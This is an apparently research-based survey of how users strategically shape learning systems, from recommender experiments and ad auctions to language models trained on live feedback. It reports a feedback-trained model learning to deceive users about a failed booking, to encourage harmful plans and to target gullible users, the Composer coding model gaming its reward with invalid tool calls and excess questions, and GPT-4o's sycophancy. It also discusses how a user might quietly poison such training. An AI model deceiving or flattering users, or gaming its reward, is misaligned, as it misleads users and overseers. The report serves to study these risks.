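A finite experiment can't show what happens in an endless game, so Park and colleagues estimated how fast regret grew. If total regret after $T$ rounds is proportional to $T^{\beta}$, regret per round tends to zero if $\beta$ is below 1. Over 500 rounds of random payoffs, with the history condensed into running totals, they estimated $\beta$ at about 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.6 for a standard algorithm. If those rates continued, making the game ten times as long would reduce regret per round by about 29% for GPT-4o and 60% for the algorithm.

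The models did worse against an opponent that reacted to them. In one test with two actions, the action to which the model had just given the higher probability cost it 10 points, and the other cost nothing. The two costs add up to 10 in every round, so the better fixed action costs at most 5 per round on average. A model that always gives one of the actions an 80% probability loses 8 per round on average, so its regret is at least 3 per round. A rule such as multiplicative weights would keep its regret low here, because it would keep the probabilities close to even and shift them slightly after each round towards the action that had just cost less. In this test and in another with noisy, alternating costs, Park and colleagues couldn't rule out that GPT-4's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. So GPT-4 may not be a no-regret learner, which must have low regret whatever the other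 player does, and Park and colleagues don't claim that it is one.

It's also unclear whether these models are mean-based. GPT-4 tended to explain its choices by referring to the sums or averages of past payoffs and to some deliberate randomness. That is close to how a mean-based learner works, and the optimizer's plan in the three-action game would succeed against a model that played this way. But such explanations may not reflect how a model chooses, and in one test GPT-4 noticed that the better action alternated every round and predicted it correctly, which a learner that looks only at running totals can't do.

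In another test, the better action alternated for a while and then stayed the same. GPT-4 did very well when it saw the full history, but its regret was much higher when it saw only the totals. A model with the full history might therefore respond to the optimizer's switch from Top to Bottom by moving to Mid long before Mid's total catches up. Park and colleagues measured the models' external regret, not how much a planning opponent could earn from them. The three-action game shows that a learner with no external regret can still be manipulated.

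The way a developer stores the history can therefore change how the model learns. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) compares eight ways of presenting the history to language-model agents that repeatedly choose routes through a congested road network. The agents came closer to equilibrium, and changed routes less often, when their prompts summarized past rounds instead of including the full transcript. Reporting regret instead of raw payoffs also helped, as did leaving out most of the information about other agents' choices. In Park and colleagues' alternating test, though, a summary made GPT-4 perform worse. A summary can remove distracting detail, but it can also hide a change in the opponent's behaviour, which a learner facing a strategic user most needs to detect.

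Training can improve how models learn from their context. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on bandit problems made seven-billion-parameter models perform about as well as standard algorithms such as UCB. Models trained on 50-round games also performed well in 300-round games. Park and colleagues trained small models directly on regret, and these models kept their regret low in the cases where GPT-4 had failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the idea to swap regret, which must be low to prevent manipulation. It proves that this training can make a minimal one-layer model follow a low-swap-regret rule. The proof doesn't show that the same training would protect a commercial language model, which has many more layers and a far larger set of possible answers.

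### When the model learns to influence the voter

Training on votes can also teach a model to influence the people who vote. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with KTO over several rounds. Each round used simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on conversations with the latest version of the model.

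In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to vote down answers that mentioned the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to raise doubts about whether they should travel. In another setting, users wanted approval for plans such as theft or drug use, and the model learned to encourage them. Earlier safety training had taught it to avoid such answers, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of further training.

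At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour. In a later test with therapy-style conversations, Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who rewarded it to 2%. The model learned to recognize these users from hints about their character, such as gullibility, and behaved normally with everyone else.

A language model can learn to answer different groups differently, so a small group of strategic users with a recognizable way of writing might steer the answers its own members get. They would not need to outweigh the honest users, as hostile voters did in the calculations for shared systems, where everyone got the same answer. The operator would have trouble noticing because most conversations would look normal.

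Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding safety examples to the training data reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

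The theorems treat the optimizer's payoffs as fixed, so they don't cover Williams and colleagues' experiments, where the model could affect how satisfied users would be later in the conversation. For example, when users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. The simulation assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy the experience, so they rated the rest of the conversation higher. Williams and colleagues mention that real users might also give false feedback on purpose to encourage harmful behaviour, but their simulated users react only to the current conversation and don't plan for later versions of the model.

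## Evidence that people shape what an algorithm learns

The theorems assume that the optimizer plans many rounds ahead and knows how the learner updates. Most users have only a rough idea of how a recommender or a chatbot learns from them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people act on that rough idea.

### A music player with random songs

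The researchers recruited 750 people online and built a music player with buttons for liking, disliking, skipping and restarting songs. They told half the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and told the other half that the study was about what music people in general like.

Everyone then listened for two five-minute sessions. In the first, participants used the player as they would use Spotify or Pandora. Before the second, the researchers told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to listening time. A third group got no new information. The player picked every song at random, so the groups differed only in what they believed about the algorithm.

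The analysis covers 657 people and excludes those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extreme ways. The table gives the average differences in the second session.

| | Expected recommendations (compared with those who didn't) | Heard that likes count more (compared with no information) | Heard that listening time counts more (compared with no information) |
|---|---|---|---|
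| Likes and dislikes | 3.6 more | 2.9 more | 3.0 fewer |
| Skips within five seconds | 3.0 more | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Other clicks on the controls | 6.9 more | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Average listening time per song | Shorter | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Participants who heard about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, about 1.8 times as many as the 6.4 rated by those who heard about listening time. The paper's abstract gives the ratio as 1.9.

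Someone who wanted to send a signal through listening time would stay longer with favourites and leave other songs sooner, so their listening times would vary more. Listening times did vary slightly more in the group told about listening time, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The people who expected recommendations rated more songs and moved on sooner. Cen and colleagues suggest that they hurried through the songs to give the algorithm more feedback, instead of staying with the ones they enjoyed. If so, they were non-myopic, but they gave up only a few minutes of listening to songs they liked.

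### Were they pleasing the experimenter?

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, and telling them that likes count more could work as a hint to click "like". Cen and colleagues argue that such hints can't explain all their results. The instructions never mentioned clicking the other controls, yet people who expected recommendations clicked those controls more. Each participant also saw only one description of the study's purpose, so they couldn't easily guess what the researchers were comparing. And the group that heard about listening time clicked "like" less, although its instructions didn't mention likes.

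This last argument is the weakest, because a participant who hears that listening time counts more can easily infer that likes count less. The case is stronger for the effect of expecting recommendations. That effect was also larger among people who often use music services, who presumably have more to gain from good recommendations. They gave 4.7 more likes and dislikes when they expected recommendations, compared with 1.5 more among the rest.

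Hearing that likes count more had about the same effect on people who expected recommendations as on those who expected none. This fits less well with planning, because if people used likes to get better recommendations, the information should have mattered most to those who expected them. Cen and colleagues found the result surprising and suggest that people already believed likes were the best way to influence an algorithm. Habit or compliance could also explain part of the response to the descriptions.

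The experiment tested at most one step of looking ahead. Because the songs were random, participants never saw the algorithm react and could not adjust their feedback in response, as the optimizer in the theorems can.

### What people say they do

After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them. ChatGPT classified 47% of the written answers as clear cases of people changing their behaviour to influence later recommendations, 28% as showing no such behaviour and 25% as unclear. These figures are rough, because the question included examples of the behaviour and the 47% is an average over ten rounds of classification with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

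The answers describe many tactics. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Others leave a playlist running for a day or two, search in a private browsing window or keep several accounts. One YouTube user deliberately likes bad videos and dislikes good ones so that the site can't profile them accurately.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) surveyed 100 American TikTok users and found that nearly 60% do something to influence their feed. Some watch videos to the end without enjoying them because the videos belong to a category they want in their feed. One user presses "like" on animal and comedy videos when the feed gets too dark.

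*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, a research agenda from 2023, instead expects most users to choose whatever they like best at the moment. The two views can both be right, because a person who sometimes skips a video to protect their feed may respond to hundreds of others without considering how the feed will change. Both surveys also recruited people through websites for paid online tasks, and these participants may think about algorithms more than most people do. The surveys recorded what people try, without checking whether it works.

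### When the user and the platform want the same thing

Users do much of this to help the system serve them, and both sides can benefit. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) describes a film site that earns a point for every click. Its model allows for only three kinds of user: those who click only on horror films, only on comedies, or on anything.

Suppose a user likes 80% of the horror films and 10% of the comedies. A naive user clicks on every film they like. Because these include a few comedies, the site eventually predicts that this user will click on anything and recommends both kinds equally. A strategic user ignores all the comedies, even the ones they like.

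| | Naive user | Strategic user |
|---|---|---|
| What the site concludes | Clicks on anything | Clicks only on horror |
| Share of horror films in the feed | 50% | 99% |
| Clicks on liked films per 100 recommendations | 45 | 79 |

Both the user and the site do better when the user is strategic. The user steers by committing to one rule throughout, which doesn't require a changing sequence of actions.

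The site can still suffer later because its records are now misleading. If it decides to show fewer violent films, its data will wrongly suggest that this user never clicks on comedies. Cen and colleagues also show that when users are strategic, giving the site a richer set of user types to choose from can lower its payoff. Slower updates deter people who discount the future, but they would probably make little difference in this model, where users care about where the feed ends up and not how long it takes. Cen and colleagues recommend removing the reason to pretend, for example by letting users choose between several algorithms.

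Haupt and colleagues show that this behaviour can hurt other users, even when the platform's goals match its users' exactly. In their example, a majority and a minority both enjoy mainstream videos, and each group also has videos of its own. New users see a random mixture, and then the platform chooses one kind to recommend. It classifies anyone who has watched mainstream videos but none of the minority's as part of the majority. A minority user could be misclassified just because few of the minority's videos came up early. If later recommendations matter enough, this user is better off skipping mainstream videos that they would have enjoyed.

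When many members of a group exaggerate in this way, the platform assumes that they all do, and someone who responds naturally is more likely to get the wrong feed. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each member would do at least as well if the others in their group stopped exaggerating. One remedy is for the platform to ignore mainstream videos when it judges people's tastes, and to tell users that it does. The harm to others is a theoretical result, and neither the surveys nor the music experiment measured whether one person's efforts changed anyone else's recommendations.

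### Paying to teach an AI

People give up almost nothing when they click "like", so likes are weak evidence of how much they would give up to influence a learner. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or gets nothing. Participants responded to 24 offers, some from an AI and some from other people. The researchers told one group that their answers would train an AI they would face in a later session.

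Participants who were told about the AI training rejected more offers of $3 or less than participants who were not. In a second experiment, people rejected such offers about equally often whether they expected to face the AI themselves or believed that only other people would. Many participants apparently wanted the AI to be fair even if they gained nothing from it.

Participants had little to lose by rejecting an unfair offer, at most 15 cents, because they received only 5% of the outcome of one randomly chosen round. They also didn't know how the AI would learn, so they couldn't have calculated what a rejection would achieve.

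*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their behaviour to train an AI. According to Government Technology, participants who came back two or three days later kept playing the same way, even after the researchers told them they were no longer training an AI. Someone rejecting offers only in order to influence the AI would have stopped then, so habit seems to explain at least some of the behaviour.

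One direct way to test whether people plan ahead is to have them play against a learner that reacts to their moves. In *Rage against the machines*, Duersch, Kolb and colleagues ran an internet experiment in which people played against computers that each used one of five learning rules. The participants did not know which rule they faced. One of the rules was fictitious play, which is mean-based. Participants often tried to influence the computer's later moves, and every rule except imitation could be exploited.

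This experiment is the closest match to the theory, but a player can exploit a learner without finding the best sequence of actions. In the experiment's production game between two firms, one firm can gain just by keeping its output high until its rival learns to produce less. That takes some patience, but the player doesn't have to change its plan over time or earn more than the Stackelberg value.

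### Bidders in search advertising

People also adapt to automated systems when money is at stake. Cen and colleagues cite Uber drivers who cancel low-paying rides because they have learned that the company's algorithm doesn't penalize them for it. The evidence from advertisers is more detailed. In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) studied bids from June 2002 to June 2003 for 1,000 popular search terms on Overture, which sold advertisements next to search results. The highest bidder got the top position and paid its own bid for each click.

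In Edelman and Ostrovsky's example, a click is worth $0.60 to one advertiser and $0.80 to another. When the second bids $0.61, the first can't profitably outbid it and drops to the minimum of $0.05, which still gets second place. The second advertiser then lowers its bid to $0.06, and the two outbid each other a cent at a time until they reach $0.61 again. The researchers found this sawtooth pattern for most search terms. Software that adjusted bids automatically made it more pronounced.

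They estimate that an auction designed to make truthful bidding the best strategy would have raised Overture's revenue by at least 7% on terms with ten or more bidders. For the average term, however, their estimate of revenue under the new rules was a third lower than the actual figure. (Both estimates are lower bounds, because they assume that advertisers' highest bids were the most they were willing to pay.)

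The cycles outlasted Overture's original rules. In 2005, after search engines had changed their auctions, Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the rankings for ten search terms on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes for nearly two weeks. The top advertisement typically kept its place for only 14 minutes. They couldn't see the bids, but thought the value of a click was unlikely to change so often. They also considered a rule that would let advertisers change their bids only a few times a day, but doubted it would end strategic bidding.

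The advertisers were reacting to one another under fixed auction rules, so these sawtooth cycles aren't evidence that anyone trained a learning algorithm. Raising a bid by one cent to regain the top position is a response to the rival's current bid and requires no long-term plan. An advertiser who understood a rival's bidding software could have planned around its next bids, but the cycles arise even if nobody plans ahead.

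## Deployed systems that learn from their users

### Chatbots between releases

The model behind a leading chatbot doesn't learn while people talk to it. Developers usually train a model, fix its weights, test it and then release it, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Any feedback they collect after release changes the weights only when they train the next version. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* pointed out in January 2026. A chatbot that seems to remember someone is looking up stored notes.

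Downes (2026) wrote in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that this was still the norm at the end of November 2026. Downes was commenting on a new paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues about a language model that can adjust its own weights. Fan and colleagues tested the model by giving it a damaged version to repair, which is very different from learning from strangers' reactions.

Developers have technical and safety reasons to keep a deployed model's weights fixed. New training tends to overwrite what a model already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer adds that if a model updated after every piece of feedback, hostile users could easily teach it to be racist. Users with legitimate purposes could also make a model less safe. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns continuously from users who object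 when it refuses a request. Most of these users have a legitimate purpose, so the assistant learns to comply when users object, even when a user's purpose is harmful.

Developers have a commercial incentive to build models that keep learning after release, which is called continual learning. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that developers would solve continual learning during 2026. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from the summer of 2026, argues that a lab whose model improves with use would gain a growing lead, and that labs may subsidise customers who let the model train on their work. It also asks how a lab that pools learning across users would stop some of them from planting hidden behaviour in the shared model.

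Separate weights for each customer would avoid the pooling, but they are expensive to run. Hardware is efficient only when thousands of requests use the same weights at once, so the Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that a personal copy for one individual could be a hundred times less computationally efficient. A large company could send enough requests to run its own copy efficiently. If that is right, the first language models with weights that adapt to one customer will mostly belong to organisations, and an employee who wanted to steer one would compete with hundreds or thousands of colleagues instead of millions of strangers.

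Product descriptions can make the shift to continual learning look further along than it is. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* notes that "continual learning" can refer to a memory, to an agent that revises its own instructions, or to changes in the model's weights. For now, the clearest deployed examples of constant learning are social media recommendation algorithms, which Transformer describes as continual learners of a kind. Among language models, Cursor's Composer is much closer to the learner in the theorems than an ordinary chatbot is.

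### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer edits code and runs commands for programmers who use Cursor's software. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues at Cursor described how the company trains Composer on live use. Cursor first used the method on Tab, its code-completion feature.

Cursor's software records how users react to the current version of the model, and the company converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards. It then updates all of the model's weights and tests the new version on several benchmarks, including its own, CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the new version to users. Each cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

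Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer 1.5, in which users were randomly assigned different versions. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and they give no margins of error for them.

Composer also learned two ways to raise its reward without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands it issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose a successful edit earns 1 point, a failed one loses 1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. Trying the task would earn −0.4 points on average, while an invalid tool call would earn 0 because Cursor discarded the example. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls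 as failures.

The second was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of attempting a risky edit. Asking is often right, but the reward function didn't penalize asking too often, and Composer edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch in live training than in simulated training, because real users want their work done and complain when it isn't. That argument assumes users are sincere. In both of these cases, the model exploited a flaw in how Cursor calculated the reward. A strategic user would instead supply a misleading signal, and a model that followed it would be doing what the reward function was designed to encourage.

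### What one programmer could change

Composer's fast updates would help a strategic user. Someone who gives misleading feedback in the morning could try the resulting version in the afternoon and adjust, much as the optimizer does in the theorems. The delay is also too short to be much of a deterrent, since a person who discounts the future by 1% a day loses only about 0.2% of a benefit by waiting five hours for it.

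Some signals are easier to fake than others. A programmer who wants to fake approval has to put up with a bad edit, but faking dissatisfaction takes one typed sentence. Jackson and colleagues say that feedback usually arrives within an hour of an edit. They don't say how long an edit has to stay in the code to count as a success, or whether they limit the influence of a single account.

Large batches limit a strategic user's influence. If a cycle used two billion tokens and one programmer produced two million of them, that programmer would supply a thousandth of the data. Training needs large batches even when users are honest, because the rewards are so noisy that smaller batches show no progress. A programmer who saw Composer change would struggle to tell whether their own feedback had caused it. Synthetic tasks also influence the model. Cursor trained a later version, Composer 2.5, on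 25 times as many of them as it used for Composer 2.

But a user who supplies a small share of all the feedback can supply a large share of the feedback on one subject, and in the laboratory poisoning tests, a few examples were enough when no other data contradicted them. This suggests that a programmer would have a better chance of making Composer favour an obscure software library than of making its code worse in general. The tests before release should catch a general decline in coding ability, but a preference for one working library over another might not lower any score. Jackson and colleagues don't describe anyone testing either kind of steering on Composer, so these ideas remain guesses based on experiments on other models.

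Composer also differs from a mean-based learner in that it keeps no running total of past feedback for new feedback to overcome. Each update uses data entirely or almost entirely from the current version, and older feedback affects later versions only through the weights. The plan in the three-action game exploited the lag that a running total creates. How much lag Composer has depends on how quickly new training erases the effects of old training, which Jackson and colleagues don't report.

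Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work, which would give each programmer a larger share of the feedback. It also expects agents to work for hours before a user responds. Feedback would then be rarer, and a user who rejected good work to mislead the model could lose hours of progress instead of one edit.

### Meta's case against training directly on reactions

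Meta has tried similar signals and decided not to use them as direct rewards. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model went through fifteen versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024, and seven of those eight increased engagement in week-long A/B tests.

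Nie and colleagues trained models to predict how a user would react to an answer, such as by giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, the predictions for these two reactions largely agreed with a preference model that Meta had trained on comparisons by paid annotators. Even so, the researchers concluded that the predictions were unsuitable as rewards for reinforcement learning, because the chat model could exploit several biases in them.

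| What users do | What a model would learn from it |
|---|---|
| Skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question, then give one to the final answer | To give long answers instead of asking questions |
| Give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when characters often say "thank you" or "have a good night" | To flatter |
| Rate some activities, such as romantic role play, more or less favourably than others, such as making images | To recognise the activity, not to judge the answer |
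| Show their mood in earlier messages | To rely on that mood more than on the latest answer |

All of these biases come from sincere reactions. The first would push the model in the opposite direction from Composer, which learned to ask too many questions. A signal's bias therefore depends heavily on the details of the product and the reward.

Meta found a more limited use for the predictions, in rejection sampling. A model writes several answers to a message from a real conversation, a reward model scores them, and the best answer becomes a training example if its score is high enough. The predicted reactions are additional scores in this ranking. Reinforcement learning then relies mainly on the annotators' preferences. A strategic user can still affect which answers Meta keeps, but only among those a model has written, and the annotators' judgments count for more.

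Nie and colleagues compared each version of their model with its predecessor by scoring both versions' answers with two reward models. Version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons under the reward model trained on users' conversations, far more than usual, but only 43.7% under the one trained on internal conversations. In the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that they had trained the model too hard on an unreliable score. They now aim to keep these win rates below 65% and treat a large gap between them as a warning. That check could also help against strategic users, who can influence the conversations used to train one reward model but not the other. However, it relies on averages, so it could easily miss a change confined to one subject.

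Some routine data cleaning gives further protection. Meta removes messages that closely resemble one another, so sending the same request a thousand times would achieve little. It also limits each character to 3% of the conversations in the training data. This does not cap any one person's share, because a person could use many characters.

Meta's system keeps a long record, mostly of the annotators' judgments. Each new preference model learns from all the comparisons collected so far, whereas Nie and colleagues rebuild the rejection-sampling data for every version from recent user conversations. Someone hoping to exploit the lasting influence of old feedback would therefore have to influence the annotators, perhaps through the conversations Meta gives them to judge.

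Slower learning would have reduced Meta's engagement. In an A/B test, a model trained on messages from the latest version's conversations had 10.6% more engagement depth than one trained on messages from earlier versions. Jackson and colleagues likewise say that older data would make Composer more likely to over-optimize its reward. Delaying learning as a defence therefore conflicts with what both companies learned about training a good product.

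Ignoring feedback altogether would have drawbacks too. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected complaints and corrections from real conversations and asked models to revise the answers. The larger of two models fixed the problem in 89% of cases when it saw the feedback and 70% when it didn't. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. The models read the feedback as part of their input rather than being trained on it, but the results suggest that users supply information the models lack.

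Screening user feedback is difficult. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to keep only feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it kept 47.9%. A person who checked 165 of its decisions agreed with 86.1% of them. Such a filter would remove someone's wish for a vegan recipe, but a strategic user could word a false claim as a general correction. Asking a model whether the feedback improved the answer isn't reliable either. In cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem, an automated judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. A company that relied on this judge to block false feedback would also block many honest corrections.

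### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

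Training for this update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, attributes the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

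No attacker was involved, as far as OpenAI's accounts show. People voted for answers they liked, and the model became more agreeable with everyone. This is good evidence that ratings can help change a major chatbot's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what a small group could do, because ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and OpenAI can't separate the effect of their votes from the effects of the other changes. Hostile voters could probably push a model most easily in a direction that honest votes already favour.

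Checks like OpenAI's could miss the effects of strategic feedback too. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, and their votes and usage looked good. But if people's votes favour flattery during training, they are likely to favour it during testing as well. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and although some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off", it released the update because of the positive results. Composer's A/B test may also repeat the biases of training, since its measures of success resemble the reactions that Cursor turns into rewards.

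Afterwards OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B test results look good. It also planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would be harder for a strategic user to fake, because they would have to keep coming back and acting satisfied, though many automated accounts would make that easier.

The slow pace of releases already made it hard for a user to plan. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a user who wanted to vary their votes from one update to the next would have had only a few chances to do so, without knowing which votes the company used.

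### What happened to Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of users corrupting an AI system. Microsoft put it on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and people soon got it to post racist and other offensive messages. According to a history in the AI Incident Database, the company suspended the account within 16 hours, after Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets.

Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. It didn't say what the vulnerability was, as The Next Web (2016) noted. PCWorld reported a widespread belief that Tay both repeated and learned phrases when people asked it to "repeat after me". The claim on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", quoted in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, gave this belief some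 support.

Later accounts often treat the belief as established. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entry on Tay, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, describes a bot that trained on its conversations and attackers who used the "repeat after me" function to skew its data. Microsoft never published the details that would confirm this.

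Repeating a phrase on request doesn't require any learning. Tay might also have stored phrases and reused them, or Microsoft's software might have updated the model itself. A screenshot of one offensive tweet would look much the same in each case. To tell whether Tay had learned, one would need to know how its answers to people who hadn't fed it such phrases changed over the day.

Even if Tay did learn, the attack was crude compared with those in the theorems. Many people pushed the bot in one direction and enjoyed the result immediately. Nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that they gave up anything early to gain more later.

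### Looking for a planned campaign

None of these accounts of Composer, Meta's characters, ChatGPT or Tay describes a user who steered the system with a planned sequence of changing feedback. The closest example from a deployed system in the earlier sections is advertisers' bids moving in cycles, which can happen without such a plan. There may be recorded cases that this report doesn't cover.

The ATLAS catalogue also includes a 2020 incident at VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files. According to the copy in PromptRiskDB, researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Someone had used a program to produce many mutated versions of a file and submitted them to the service. Some of the mutants couldn't run, but they still counted as members of the family. This was an attempt to feed a learning system false data, but the files arrived in one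 short burst, and there is no sign in the account that the sender changed tactics in response to what the system learned.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that nobody has tried. People noticed Tay because its tweets were public and offensive. A coding model that recommends one company's library slightly more often would not attract that kind of attention, and the false feedback behind it would look like ordinary approval. Whoever gave the feedback would have good reason to keep quiet. The company running the system might find the pattern in its logs, but publishing it would show others how to repeat the attack.

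How much weight to give the lack of reports depends on how likely a successful campaign is to become public. Suppose someone initially sees a 50% chance that a planned campaign has worked somewhere. If one successful campaign in a hundred would become public, finding no report should lower that estimate only to 49.7%. If nine in ten would, it should fall to about 9%. Nine in ten may be reasonable for noisy vandalism like the attack on Tay, but one in a hundred seems closer to the truth for a quiet commercial campaign.

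Proving manipulation in the strict sense would be harder still, because it requires a comparison with the best constant policy. Even someone who confessed wouldn't know what a different policy would have earned. The operator could run the comparison by retraining copies of the model on altered logs, but nobody outside the company can do this.
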